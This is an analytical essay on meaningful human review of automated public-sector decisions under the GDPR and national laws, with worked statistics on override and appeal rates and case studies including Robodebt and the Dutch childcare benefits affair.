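In August 2020, the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the legislature provided a suitable legal basis. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020, reasoning that the decisions were not solely automated because the adviser made the final decision.

On 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. Following the EU court, it held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision if the score largely determined what the adviser then did, even if the adviser had a formal right to depart from it. The lower court had not established how strongly advisers would rely on the score in practice, so it had to re-examine the case.

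The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites the case in its draft guidance to support the point that a controller must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt results uncritically. Training is necessary, but even well-trained advisers may follow the score if the agency gives them too little time with each job seeker. After the 2023 ruling, an Austrian court has to look at what advisers do as well as at their instructions.

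### The Dutch advice on risk selection

Automated risk selection raises the question of what counts as real human review even before a decision is made. In 2024 the Dutch government's lawyers advised that it could probably fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The finance ministry asked the Dutch data protection authority (AP) whether the tax administration needed new legislation for the software that selects tax returns for checking.

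The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) replied on 10 October 2024 with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. It interpreted the main terms broadly. A "decision" is any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual, so flagging a tax return is a decision. If software marks 1 per cent of applicants as risky, it has also profiled the other 99 per cent as low-risk.

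On this reading, the requirement of a legal or similarly significant effect limits the scope of Article 22. A request for more information, a routine check or a greater chance that the authority discovers a real mistake normally has no such effect. That changes if the flag automatically leads to an unannounced home visit, or if the agency shares it with other public bodies. A flag can also have a significant effect if it leads to another full check every year. Here the AP drew on related judgments that the Amsterdam appeal court gave on the same day as its ruling on account closures, in which the court considered the effect of repeated automated decisions on drivers' income.

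The AP concluded that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law, on five conditions:

- They have investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
- The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
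- The person can find out about the selection, at the latest when the authority announces its final decision.

The third condition matters a great deal because it allows the state to profile millions of people without asking parliament for a specific law. The official has to intervene before a flag has consequences. If only the computer decides who gets a home visit, and the official doesn't know how the selection rule works, the AP regards the visit as the result of a solely automated decision.

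The AP then applied this to income tax. Selection rules check every return, and many rest on general assumptions, for example that first-time home buyers often make mistakes. If no rule flags the return, the system issues the tax assessment automatically. The assessment has legal effect and is solely automated, but the AP did not consider it a product of profiling, because the amount follows from the facts in the return, not from the assumption about home buyers.

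This distinction matters because Dutch law allows public bodies to automate decisions only if they are not based on profiling. The law also leaves each body to devise its own safeguards. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) considered this incompatible with the GDPR because safeguards are supposed to be imposed on the body from outside. For ordinary tax assessments, it found that the general Dutch statute on administrative decisions provides the missing safeguards through its duties to give reasons and hear objections.

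If a rule flags the return, an employee may check it by hand. The resulting assessment normally falls outside Article 22, because the employee at least finds out whether the assumption behind the flag is true of this taxpayer. The AP made an exception for cases where the employee does not know precisely how the selection rule works.

That standard is demanding, and the AP has since described it more mildly. In the guidance and the August 2025 annex, it is enough that employees understand the tool in outline. The difference matters because some agencies deliberately hide the selection method from their staff. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, surveyed 86 Dutch public service bodies and held group interviews with eleven. Only 42 per cent answered the full questionnaire,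 so the results are indicative. In some organisations employees knew the decision tree behind a selection, and in others they did not, sometimes so that they would judge the file without prejudice.

In its guidance, the AP warns against showing reviewers a label such as "potential fraudster" first, but it also expects them to understand the tool. An agency could probably meet both expectations by teaching reviewers how the tool works in general and showing them the reason for a particular flag only after they have formed a view. A reviewer who never learns the reason cannot check whether the assumption behind it holds.

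Nearly all the organisations that Drouen and colleagues interviewed took human intervention for granted. Many saw little connection between the automated selection and the final decision, because an inspector might read the file, visit the person and establish a violation before imposing a fine. One more sceptical interviewee observed that a person who merely initials a result is still doing what the computer decides. Another admitted that employees got no explanation of what the system had done, so the organisation did not yet meet the AP's standard.

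### The tax administration's answer

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has supervised the tax administration's handling of personal data under a special five-year arrangement since April 2024. In March 2025 it asked for details of every selection tool. The administration was using more than 100, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of them and none for almost 15 per cent, and it did not know whether there was any for the rest.

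A tool without human intervention is not automatically unlawful, since its results may have no significant effect. The AP also did not accept the administration's figure for tools with human intervention without question, and told it to examine whether the reported intervention was meaningful. For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no documented basis. Fewer than 10 per cent had a data protection impact assessment. The European guidelines expect a controller to record human involvement in that assessment.

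On 8 August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) wrote to the state secretary responsible for taxation that it seriously doubted the tools met the conditions of its 2024 advice (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). It urgently asked for a plan by 1 December to test all the tools.

The administration did not claim that its reviews were adequate. An internal memo, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), summarised the AP's finding that the available information did not show whether the administration complied with Article 22. One of the three concerns it listed was that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet show that it did. The memo promised that the plan would be delivered on time. On 10 September, the state secretary sent the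 AP's letter and a response to parliament in the Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025).

The two sides also disagreed about terminology. The administration preferred the term "meaningful human contribution" for involvement before a decision, to distinguish it from the intervention a citizen can request afterwards. The AP uses one term for both and applies the same requirements to both. It added that an agency cannot justify profiling by offering a human review after the decision has taken effect.

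The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) confirmed in its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) that it had received the plan on 1 December 2025. It welcomed the plan but raised points about the timetable and the inventory of tools. On 11 November 2026, the AP published its findings on data protection in the tax administration as a whole. Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026) reports that the administration failed on ten of twelve points and still could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention. A spokesperson said the tax administration was not satisfied with the conclusions and would look for improvements it could make sooner, but that getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

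Many Dutch tax officials may check flagged returns carefully, and none of this proves otherwise. But the GDPR requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies, so careful checks do little to help the administration if they leave no record.

### What would prove that a review is real?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends tracking how often reviewers override the software, but only as a starting point for further investigation. A very low rate may be a sign that reviewers are deferring to the software, and in SCHUFA the court gave considerable weight to the fact that banks almost always followed a low score. But the rate would also be low if the software were nearly always right.

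The override rate depends on three things: the share of results that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong results that reviewers change (*h*), and the share of correct results that they change by mistake (*f*). In a formula,

override rate = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The override rate alone does not show how well reviewers catch errors. If reviewers override four results in every thousand and never change a correct one, the software may have made four errors, all of which they caught, or 20 errors, of which they missed 16. The log looks the same in both cases. A higher rate does not prove that the review is good either, because reviewers may be changing correct results.

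An agency can separate these possibilities by collecting more evidence. The AP suggests secretly inserting wrong results and counting how many the reviewers find, which gives an estimate of *h*. It also suggests giving reviewers some cases without the software's answer. Comparing their decisions with the software's gives a rough idea of how often the two differ, although the human decision is not always correct. The main weakness of planted errors is that somebody has to think of them, so they show whether reviewers notice a misplaced comma but are less informative about unusual cases that nobody foresaw.

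An agency that looks only at its overall override rate can also miss differences between groups. Respondents to the AP's consultation described "selective automation bias", in which a reviewer follows the software for one group of people and relies on personal judgement for another.

Records of how long an official spent on a case are most useful when the time is very short. An official who closes a 40-page file after 20 seconds has not read it, even if a policy document requires it. A long time is much weaker evidence of a real review, since the official may have been on the phone or waiting for the system to load.

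Written reasons are better evidence of a real review if they contain something the software did not supply. "The claimant's address is protected, and the police have confirmed that she lives in the area" could only come from someone who looked beyond the form. A standard sentence that appears under thousands of decisions does not show that anyone did. Reasons for agreeing with the software matter as much as reasons for overriding it, because most token reviews end in agreement, and agreeing becomes the easier choice if reviewers only have to explain overrides. The AP therefore wants reviewers to be able to justify both.

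Monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning the software. The AP mentions Polish job centres where staff rarely corrected the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people. A trainer had warned them not to, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

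## Which cases may be decided without a person, and how are unusual ones passed on?

Reviewers can only catch errors in the cases they see, and in a heavily automated system they see few cases. Legislation, or an agency's reading of it, determines which kinds of decision software may make alone. Within those kinds, something still has to pick out the individual claims that need a person, such as a rule written by the designers that halts automatic processing, a risk filter, a random sample or a request from the claimant.

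Because public bodies in the EU mostly need a national law to automate decisions (Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR), many countries have had to write rules on automation.

### Germany: no discretion

Germany added fully automated decisions to its procedural law in 2017. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows them only if another legal provision permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation", meaning room to judge for itself whether a criterion is met. Lawmakers therefore have to select a procedure before an authority can fully automate it, however good the software is, and they have rarely done so. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, give only a few practical examples, namely broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration.

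The section 35a test is whether the official has a choice, which is not quite the same as whether the case is simple. Some laws give the official no choice, yet depend on a phrase such as "prevailing public interest", which software can't sensibly apply. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer would like section 35a to exclude such decisions from automation too, but find no support for that reading in its legislative history. Conversely, automation may be permissible when an official has discretion on paper but only one lawful option in practice.

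An authority that automates a decision without the required legal basis acts unlawfully, but scholars tend to think the decision is still valid until someone challenges it. Even then, a court may disregard the breach as a procedural error that did not affect the outcome. If the decision required discretion, the flaw is more serious and may make the decision void.

Seven German states have copied section 35a. Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops that section's restrictions and requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly. Authorities must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means and make their contact details easy to find. Bavarian authorities can therefore automate more decisions, but people with unusual cases should at least be able to contact a person.

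The lawmakers who introduced section 35a foresaw that software would miss some facts, so they added a sentence to section 24 of the same act. That sentence requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts a person has provided that the automatic process would not pick up. A similar rule covers social benefits. If the woman with the protected address wrote to a German authority to explain the empty field, the authority would have to consider her letter, even if its software could not process it.

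This duty covers only what people tell the authority, and outside tax law no rule specifies how they should ask for an official to look at it. German law has also long allowed authorities to skip the usual hearing before an adverse decision when they use automatic systems, so the woman might not learn that the empty field was a problem until the refusal arrived. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer argue that this exception needs revision.

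### The free-text field in the German tax return

Section 155(4) of the German tax code offers a more practical solution, allowing tax offices to assess tax fully automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A return can reach an official in three main ways.

The first is up to the taxpayer. Any return that could lead to an automated assessment must include a field for information that the taxpayer thinks calls for an official. An entry there counts as a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers don't have to find a category for their problem or convince the software that it is unusual, but they need to know that something about their case is unusual and could affect their tax.

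A risk filter can also send the return to an official. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on these filters, explains that they are meant to prevent tax evasion, that officials must check the cases the filters flag, and that the technical details are secret. The secrecy makes sense because people who knew the thresholds could stay just below them, but it also prevents honest taxpayers from finding out whether the filter looks for problems like theirs.

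A filter designed to protect revenue is probably better at finding underpayments than overpayments. Yet tax offices must consider all relevant circumstances, including those that favour the taxpayer, as the Bundestag's research service explained in a 2026 paper. For someone who is about to overpay, the free-text field is likely to be the more useful route to human review.

As a third route, the tax code requires tax offices to select enough returns at random for a full check by officials. Officials must also be able to pick out returns themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the filter is meeting its objectives.

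If none of these routes leads to an official, the taxpayer can still appeal. Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025) confirms that automated assessments have full legal effect and can be appealed in the same way as manual ones.

### Finland: no case-by-case judgement

Finland's rules on automated decisions came into force on 1 May 2023. They provide the national legal basis that the GDPR requires, according to the website of Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. Varma, a pension insurer that automates old-age pension decisions, says on its page *Automated decision-making* that an authority may automate a decision if nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an official could judge whether an illness meets the legal test, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision.

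Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, noted in a presentation on the Finnish bill that it covered only rule-based systems and fully automated decisions. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office says it does not treat a decision as automated under the act if software only prepares a draft for an officer to check. If an officer approved drafts without reading them, those cases would therefore fall outside the Finnish safeguards, at least formally.

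At the Legal Register Centre, a Finnish justice agency, the system passes a case to a person when it does not meet the conditions for automation, according to the centre's *Automated decision-making*. The centre also adopts a separate decision for each type of matter it automates, setting out the grounds and the applicable laws. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) publishes its own decisions of this kind, so outsiders can see which matters it considered routine and object before they have a case of their own.

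Finnish law allows an authority to automate decisions only if the people who receive them can ask it to reconsider free of charge. The authority doesn't have to offer this when the decision gives people what they asked for. IEU Monitoring (2022) reported that the Ministry of the Interior proposed a free review in its draft law to let the Finnish Immigration Service automate decisions. An agency that wants the savings from automation therefore has to keep some staff to handle objections.

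Finnish Customs has also automated part of the reconsideration. Since January 2024, its software may grant a request that presents a new claim or new evidence, but according to the agency, an official must issue any decision that rejects the request or departs from it. This seems sensible, because people whose requests are granted in full have little need for human review.

The Finnish remedy depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko of the University of Helsinki studied all the statements submitted while the government was drafting the general legislation. They concluded that digital administration turns individuals into quality controllers, according to the university's summary, republished by India Education Diary as *Empowering Citizens*. People will usually notice if the software refuses their claim, but someone who gets €40 a month too little because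 the form did not ask about a relevant circumstance may never find out.

### France: no unexplained decisions

Under French law, it matters whether the authority can explain its software. Since 2016, authorities have had to tell people when they use an algorithm to reach an individual decision, and to provide its rules on request. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* adds that this duty extends to the source code and that French courts do not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information when an algorithm affects someone's rights.

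A 2018 law allows French authorities to make fully automated decisions that use no sensitive data, provided they control the system well enough to explain in detail how it treated the person's case. The Constitutional Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on a system that can revise its own rules without the authority's control. French law also bars authorities from deciding an internal appeal by software alone, even in the person's favour, so the Finnish customs arrangement would not be allowed in France.

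None of this sends an unusual case to an official before the decision, since the explanation comes only afterwards.

Austria's general procedural law requires a human to approve each decision, according to the Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes on a 2026 draft law that would allow full automation. In its response, *KI in der Verwaltung* (Kneidinger and Lohninger, 2026), the digital rights group epicenter.works welcomed the idea of a legal framework in principle. Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, by contrast, lists automation as one way to make a decision and sets no general conditions for it.

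### Matches in air passenger data

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria that staff have set in advance, to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must individually review every match, and authorities may not make a decision that harms a passenger based solely on the automated result.

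The Court of Justice examined the system in case C-817/19, a challenge by the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains to the Belgian law implementing the directive. In June 2022 the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Member states must give staff clear and objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and whether the processing is discriminatory. Staff must document their reviews. If their conclusion differs from the software's, the authorities must give preference to the staff's conclusion.

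The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It was concerned that it might be impossible to explain why such a system had produced a match, which would prevent staff from reviewing the match properly and passengers from challenging it effectively.

The reviews appear to make a real difference. According to the European Commission's 2020 evaluation, software matched 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019, and the national units passed on 0.11 per cent to the authorities. Of every 10,000 passengers, the software picked out 59 and staff cleared 48 of them, or about four in five. The Court put the share of incorrect matches in 2018 and 2019 even higher, at five in six or more. Staff clearly did not approve every match the software gave them, but the figures don't show how many of the remaining 11 passengers had done anything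 wrong, or how many people the software should have matched but did not.

### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will decide whether visitors who do not need a visa, such as Britons and Americans, may travel to most of Europe. It is not yet operating. *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (Euronews, 2026) reported in August that the launch had been postponed indefinitely. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reported that in mid-October there was still no confirmed date and the application portal was not open. Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a launch this year unlikely.

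The procedure has been in an EU regulation since 2018. An applicant will fill in an online form and pay €20. The central system will compare the answers with EU and international databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators, which combine details such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. If it finds no match, it will issue the authorisation automatically. The Commission expected this in more than 95 per cent of cases.

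The system can't refuse anyone by itself. If there is a hit, staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, have 12 hours to check whether it concerns the applicant. If it does, or if they are still unsure, the file goes to a national unit in a member state for manual processing. The unit must assess the risk individually and may not decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator, so an applicant can't be refused automatically for sharing an age group, a home town and an occupation with people who overstayed.

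Applicants should get a decision within 96 hours. This can take up to 14 days longer if the unit asks for more information, and up to 30 days longer if it invites the applicant to an interview. A member state can also grant an authorisation on humanitarian grounds, even after a refusal, that is valid only in its own territory. This lets officials help someone whose situation the ordinary criteria do not cover.

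A refusal must state its reasons, and the applicant can appeal in the member state that issued it, under that country's law. A Brazilian refused by the Portuguese unit would have to appeal in Portugal, from abroad and probably after the planned trip. For most travellers, the manual processing is likely to be the only review they get before their trip.

### What a filter misses

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are unusual. Its filter flags 60 per cent of the unusual claims and 3 per cent of the others. Staff decide the flagged claims and software decides the rest.

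| | Unusual claims | Ordinary claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by staff | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| Decided by software | 200 | 9,215 | 9,415 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The filter misses 200 unusual claims, which never reach the staff. It still looks good to them because more than half of the claims they see are unusual, compared with one in twenty overall. Nobody checks the software's decisions on the 200 missed claims, though some will be right because an unusual fact does not always change the result.

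The 60 per cent is also an average, so the filter may catch some kinds of unusual claim far more often than others. Designers write filters for the problems they know about. A filter might catch all 300 unusual claims that involve a protected address, income from abroad or something else on the designers' list, but none of the 200 that involve facts nobody thought to list. The people who most need an official's judgement would then be the least likely to get it.

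A machine-learned filter may not solve this. If developers train it on cases that staff corrected, it will learn to flag similar ones. A filter that flags any claim unlike the others could find some new kinds of problem, but only if they show up in the data, so it can't detect a fact that the form doesn't ask for.

The agency could make the filter more sensitive. If it flagged 90 per cent of the unusual claims and 15 per cent of the ordinary ones, staff would see 1,875 claims, more than three times as many, and software would still decide 50 unusual ones.

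Random checks are a better way to discover what the filter misses. If staff examined 500 of the 9,415 claims the software had decided, they could expect to find about 11 unusual ones. That is a lot of work for 11 claims, but each may reveal a type of case that the designers can add to the filter. The checks would also let the agency estimate roughly how many unusual claims it is missing, which it can't do from the flagged claims alone. This is a good reason to extend the German rule on random selection to other areas of law.

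A free-text field also helps, because claimants often know things about their lives that no designer foresaw. It works best for people who write well and understand which facts matter.

### The case for automation

The filter should be compared with real officials, who also overlook things. If officials decided all 10,000 claims by hand and overlooked the unusual fact in 40 per cent of the unusual ones, they would also miss 200, at a much higher cost. Tired or inattentive officials miss different people on different days, whereas a filter misses the same kind of person every time until someone changes it. This makes the filter's errors more unfair to one group, but also easier to correct once the agency knows about them.

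The strongest argument for automation is the time it frees. If each claim takes an official 20 minutes, 10,000 claims take about 3,300 hours. If officials spent those hours on only the 585 flagged claims, they would have more than five and a half hours for each. Even if the agency cut the hours by 90 per cent, they would have 34 minutes per flagged claim instead of 20. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer describe the aim of automation as freeing officials to concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that need judgement and empathy. This only works if those officials can change the result, which assessors using an Australian aged care tool are not allowed to do.

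Speed also matters to claimants. Someone who can't pay the rent needs a correct answer this week more than a carefully considered one in three months. Automation can also reach people who would never have applied. Austria pays family allowance without an application in some cases, and according to the explanatory notes to its draft law, such procedures can make it easier for people to get what they are entitled to.

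Ferrari Zumbini adds that public authorities see automation as a way to reduce subjective bias. A rule-based system gives two people with the same entries the same result, whichever office they apply to and however they come across in an interview. This is an advantage for the 9,215 ordinary claims, but less so for claimants like the woman with the protected address, whose entries do not show what makes their cases unusual.

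## Do appeals correct wrong automated decisions?

If a filter fails to flag an unusual claim for human review and software refuses it, the claimant can still appeal to a person. But many people never appeal or give up partway, and even a successful appeal may change nothing for anyone else.

### What can stop an appeal

A claimant may not know that software made the decision. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. It used fairly simple searches to test whether an ordinary person could find out if an agency used that authority. OAIC published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. In the information that agencies must publish about their work,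 four disclosed automated decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they automated anything, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automation, and even the four that disclosed automated decisions were unclear about how they used automation.

An agency may have the authority to automate decisions without using it, and OAIC did not ask the agencies what they did in practice. News reports and other outside sources suggested that two more agencies probably automated decisions. OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 17 did. Officials may still make every decision at some of them, but a claimant has no way of knowing.

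From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will have to describe the types of significant decision that computer programs make and the kinds of personal information those programs use, as Gliddon and Pollock (2026) explain in *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*. The Attorney-General's Department lists this among the duties of government agencies. The requirement should help researchers and lawyers more than claimants, since a privacy policy does not explain how an agency decided an individual case.

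People can appeal without knowing that software was involved, but they may argue the wrong point. The woman with the protected address, for example, might tell her story again in more detail because she thinks an official doubted it.

The reasons in a decision letter may not help a claimant much. If the letter says "Your income is too high", someone with no income needs to know which figure the system used and where it came from. In the EU, a claimant can demand this information under the GDPR, but the agency has a month to reply, and the time for appealing may be no longer than that. A British benefit claimant normally has one month to ask for a reconsideration and another month after the result to appeal to a tribunal. Dutch law allows six weeks at each stage.

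Other people do not appeal because they cannot afford to. Someone who appeals against a refusal goes without the benefit until they win, and someone who appeals against a demand for repayment may have to start paying before the appeal is decided. In the Netherlands, for example, an objection does not suspend the decision unless a law provides otherwise. A person who is short of money may prefer an instalment plan to a long dispute, even if they owe nothing.

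People who do object usually get an internal review first. A reviewer who runs the same check on the same data will nearly always get the same answer, so the review is useful only if the reviewer can look at other evidence or the claimant can supply some. A tribunal is more likely to consider new evidence. Higher courts are slow and expensive, but their interpretations of the law also bind agencies and lower courts in other cases.

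### How many people get through?

Britain publishes unusually detailed figures on these stages for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of a disability. An official normally decides after a health professional has assessed the claimant, so most of the mistakes behind these figures are human. The figures are still useful because an automated refusal would have to pass through the same stages.

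DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows decisions made in England and Wales from 2021 to 2025, and separates initial decisions from reviews of existing awards.

| | Initial decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions after an assessment | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Requests for reconsideration, as a share of decisions | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
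| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which the DWP gave way before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Tribunal hearings that ended in the claimant's favour | 65% | 80% |
| Decisions overturned at a hearing, as a share of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

The department loses about two out of three hearings over initial decisions, but claimants have appealed against only 7 per cent of those decisions.

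Most reconsiderations do not lead to an appeal. Of every 100 completed reconsiderations of initial decisions, 84 left the award unchanged and 34 led to an appeal, so at least 50 ended with the original decision in place and no appeal. Some of those claimants were presumably not entitled to more, and others may have been too ill to appeal. The statistics do not show how many were in each group.

The wait may also discourage people from appealing. In April 2026 a new claimant typically waited 18 weeks for the first decision, and a reconsideration took another 43 days, so nearly half a year could pass before an appeal began.

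The DWP's experience in 2019 suggests that reviewers change more awards when they have new information. That year the DWP began contacting claimants, where appropriate, to collect further evidence during the reconsideration. The share of reconsiderations that changed an award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. The DWP connects the rise with the new approach, though other things may have contributed. The share has since fallen, to 26 per cent in the quarter ending in April 2026.

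### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Neither the 65 per cent nor the 3 per cent measures how often the DWP makes wrong decisions, because people who appeal are not a random sample, and people who don't appeal may still have received a wrong one.

Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims, 5,000 of them wrongly. Ten per cent of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, compared with 2 per cent of those rightly refused. Reviewers correct 80 per cent of the errors they see and never reverse a correct refusal.

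| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 500 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Reversals | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Refusals that stand | 4,600 | 95,000 | 99,600 |

Reviewers reverse 400 of 2,400 appealed decisions, or about 17 per cent. The error rate is 5 per cent. Although the reviewers are rather good, 92 per cent of the errors remain uncorrected.

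As in the formula for overrides, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong and *h* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct when they see them. Let *a* be the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and *b* the share of rightly refused people who do. Then

reversal rate = (*e* × *a* × *h*) ÷ (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*),

share of errors corrected = *a* × *h*.

The share of errors corrected depends only on what share of wrongly refused people appeal and how often reviewers correct the error when they do. In the example, 10 per cent appeal and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those errors, so 8 per cent of all the errors are corrected. If the agency replaced its reviewers with perfect ones, it would correct 500 errors instead of 400. If it kept the same reviewers but explained its refusals clearly enough that 30 per cent of wrongly refused people appealed, it would correct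 1,200.

The clearer letters would also raise the reversal rate from 17 to 35 per cent, assuming that people who were rightly refused kept appealing as before. The agency would then seem much worse to anyone who treated the reversal rate as an error rate. Likewise, an agency could lower its reversal rate by making it harder to appeal, without making any decision more accurate.

The example assumes that everyone agrees which refusals are wrong, but in disability cases people often disagree. A tribunal that hears the claimant and sees a new medical report may reach a different result even if the official made no obvious mistake.

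### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, hundreds of people appealed and won, but the department continued the scheme. It began as a pilot in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, and moved online in September 2016. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024), then president of the tribunal that heard the appeals, describes how the scheme worked.

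People on benefits who worked part-time or casually had to report their income every fortnight, because it affected how much they received. Robodebt compared these reports with the income employers had declared to the tax office. But the tax data often covered much longer periods, so the system divided the total evenly between the fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual income in each one.

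Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$13,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other half and correctly reports no income. If her employer's record gives only the annual total, averaging assigns her A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have concealed A$500 of income in every fortnight she was on benefit.

Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rules. The system would calculate an overpayment of A$175 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$2,275. The department also added an unjustified 10 per cent "recovery fee", so she would receive a demand for A$2,502.50 although she owed nothing. Averaging would have done no harm to someone who earned the same amount every fortnight.

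Before Robodebt, the department also compared its records with tax data, but a compliance officer then examined the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, benefit recipients had to disprove the alleged overpayment themselves. If they did not reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed that the debt existed. The alleged overpayments went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry. Many people would have needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. Meanwhile, the department deducted money from current benefits and tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

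People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the use of averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in about 114. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission found that in the 114 decisions the tribunal had not considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

In a case in March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, put legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department sent written submissions instead of attending, but it did not answer two of his questions or discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful. The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge the ruling, but it did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, although its duties in litigation required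 it to.

First-level hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. The department never challenged a first-level decision against averaging. A challenge would have moved the dispute to the second level, where decisions were usually public. In May 2018, someone recommended against challenging a first-level decision in one case because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

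When the department lost an appeal, it had to give up only that person's debt, whereas a public defeat could have forced it to give up all of them. People who won had no reason to go further once their own debts were gone, and other recipients never heard that they had won. Kyrou recounts that the department justified itself by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected averaging.

The commission also found that nobody had told the department's most senior official about the adverse rulings, although the law required that official to take account of relevant ones. The manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, which works out to about 33 decisions per person.

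The department could not ignore the Federal Court as easily, but it could still settle. When Madeleine Masterton took her case there in early 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Deanna Amato then sued over another debt based on averaging. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was invalid, and the court made orders to that effect. The scheme ended the following year. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily reported, and several people had taken their own lives while the department pursued them for false debts.

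### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Robodebt lasted as long as it did because the department ignored tribunals that ruled against it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the highest administrative court upheld the agency's decisions for years.

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents an advance that covers part of their childcare costs. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined those with high scores. Other parents came under suspicion because they used a childminding agency that a fraud team was investigating. Officials, not software, then stopped the payments and demanded money back. This was risk selection followed by human decisions, which were often harsher than the model's errors alone could explain.

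Much of the harshness came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law. Suppose childcare cost €12,000 in a year, the state advanced €10,000 and the parent had to pay the remaining €2,000. If she had paid €500 too little, or had no receipt for that amount, the administration might decide that she had not met the conditions and reclaim the whole €10,000, 20 times the shortfall.

Parents objected and went to court. But the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the final court of appeal in these cases, held that the law did not allow a smaller benefit for the costs a parent had proved, or a smaller repayment because the full amount would ruin her. Some district judges tried a milder approach, which the Division rejected. After that, a parent who argued only that the demand was disproportionate could expect to lose at every level.

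On 23 October 2019 the Division reversed its position and held that the administration could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid, and that it had to weigh the parent's interests before reclaiming the full amount. Parliament had not changed the provisions, which the judges had previously interpreted as leaving no room for this.

A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised the administrative courts along with the government and parliament, and the government resigned in January 2021. Later that year the Division acknowledged, in a review of its own conduct, that it had kept to the strict line for too long.

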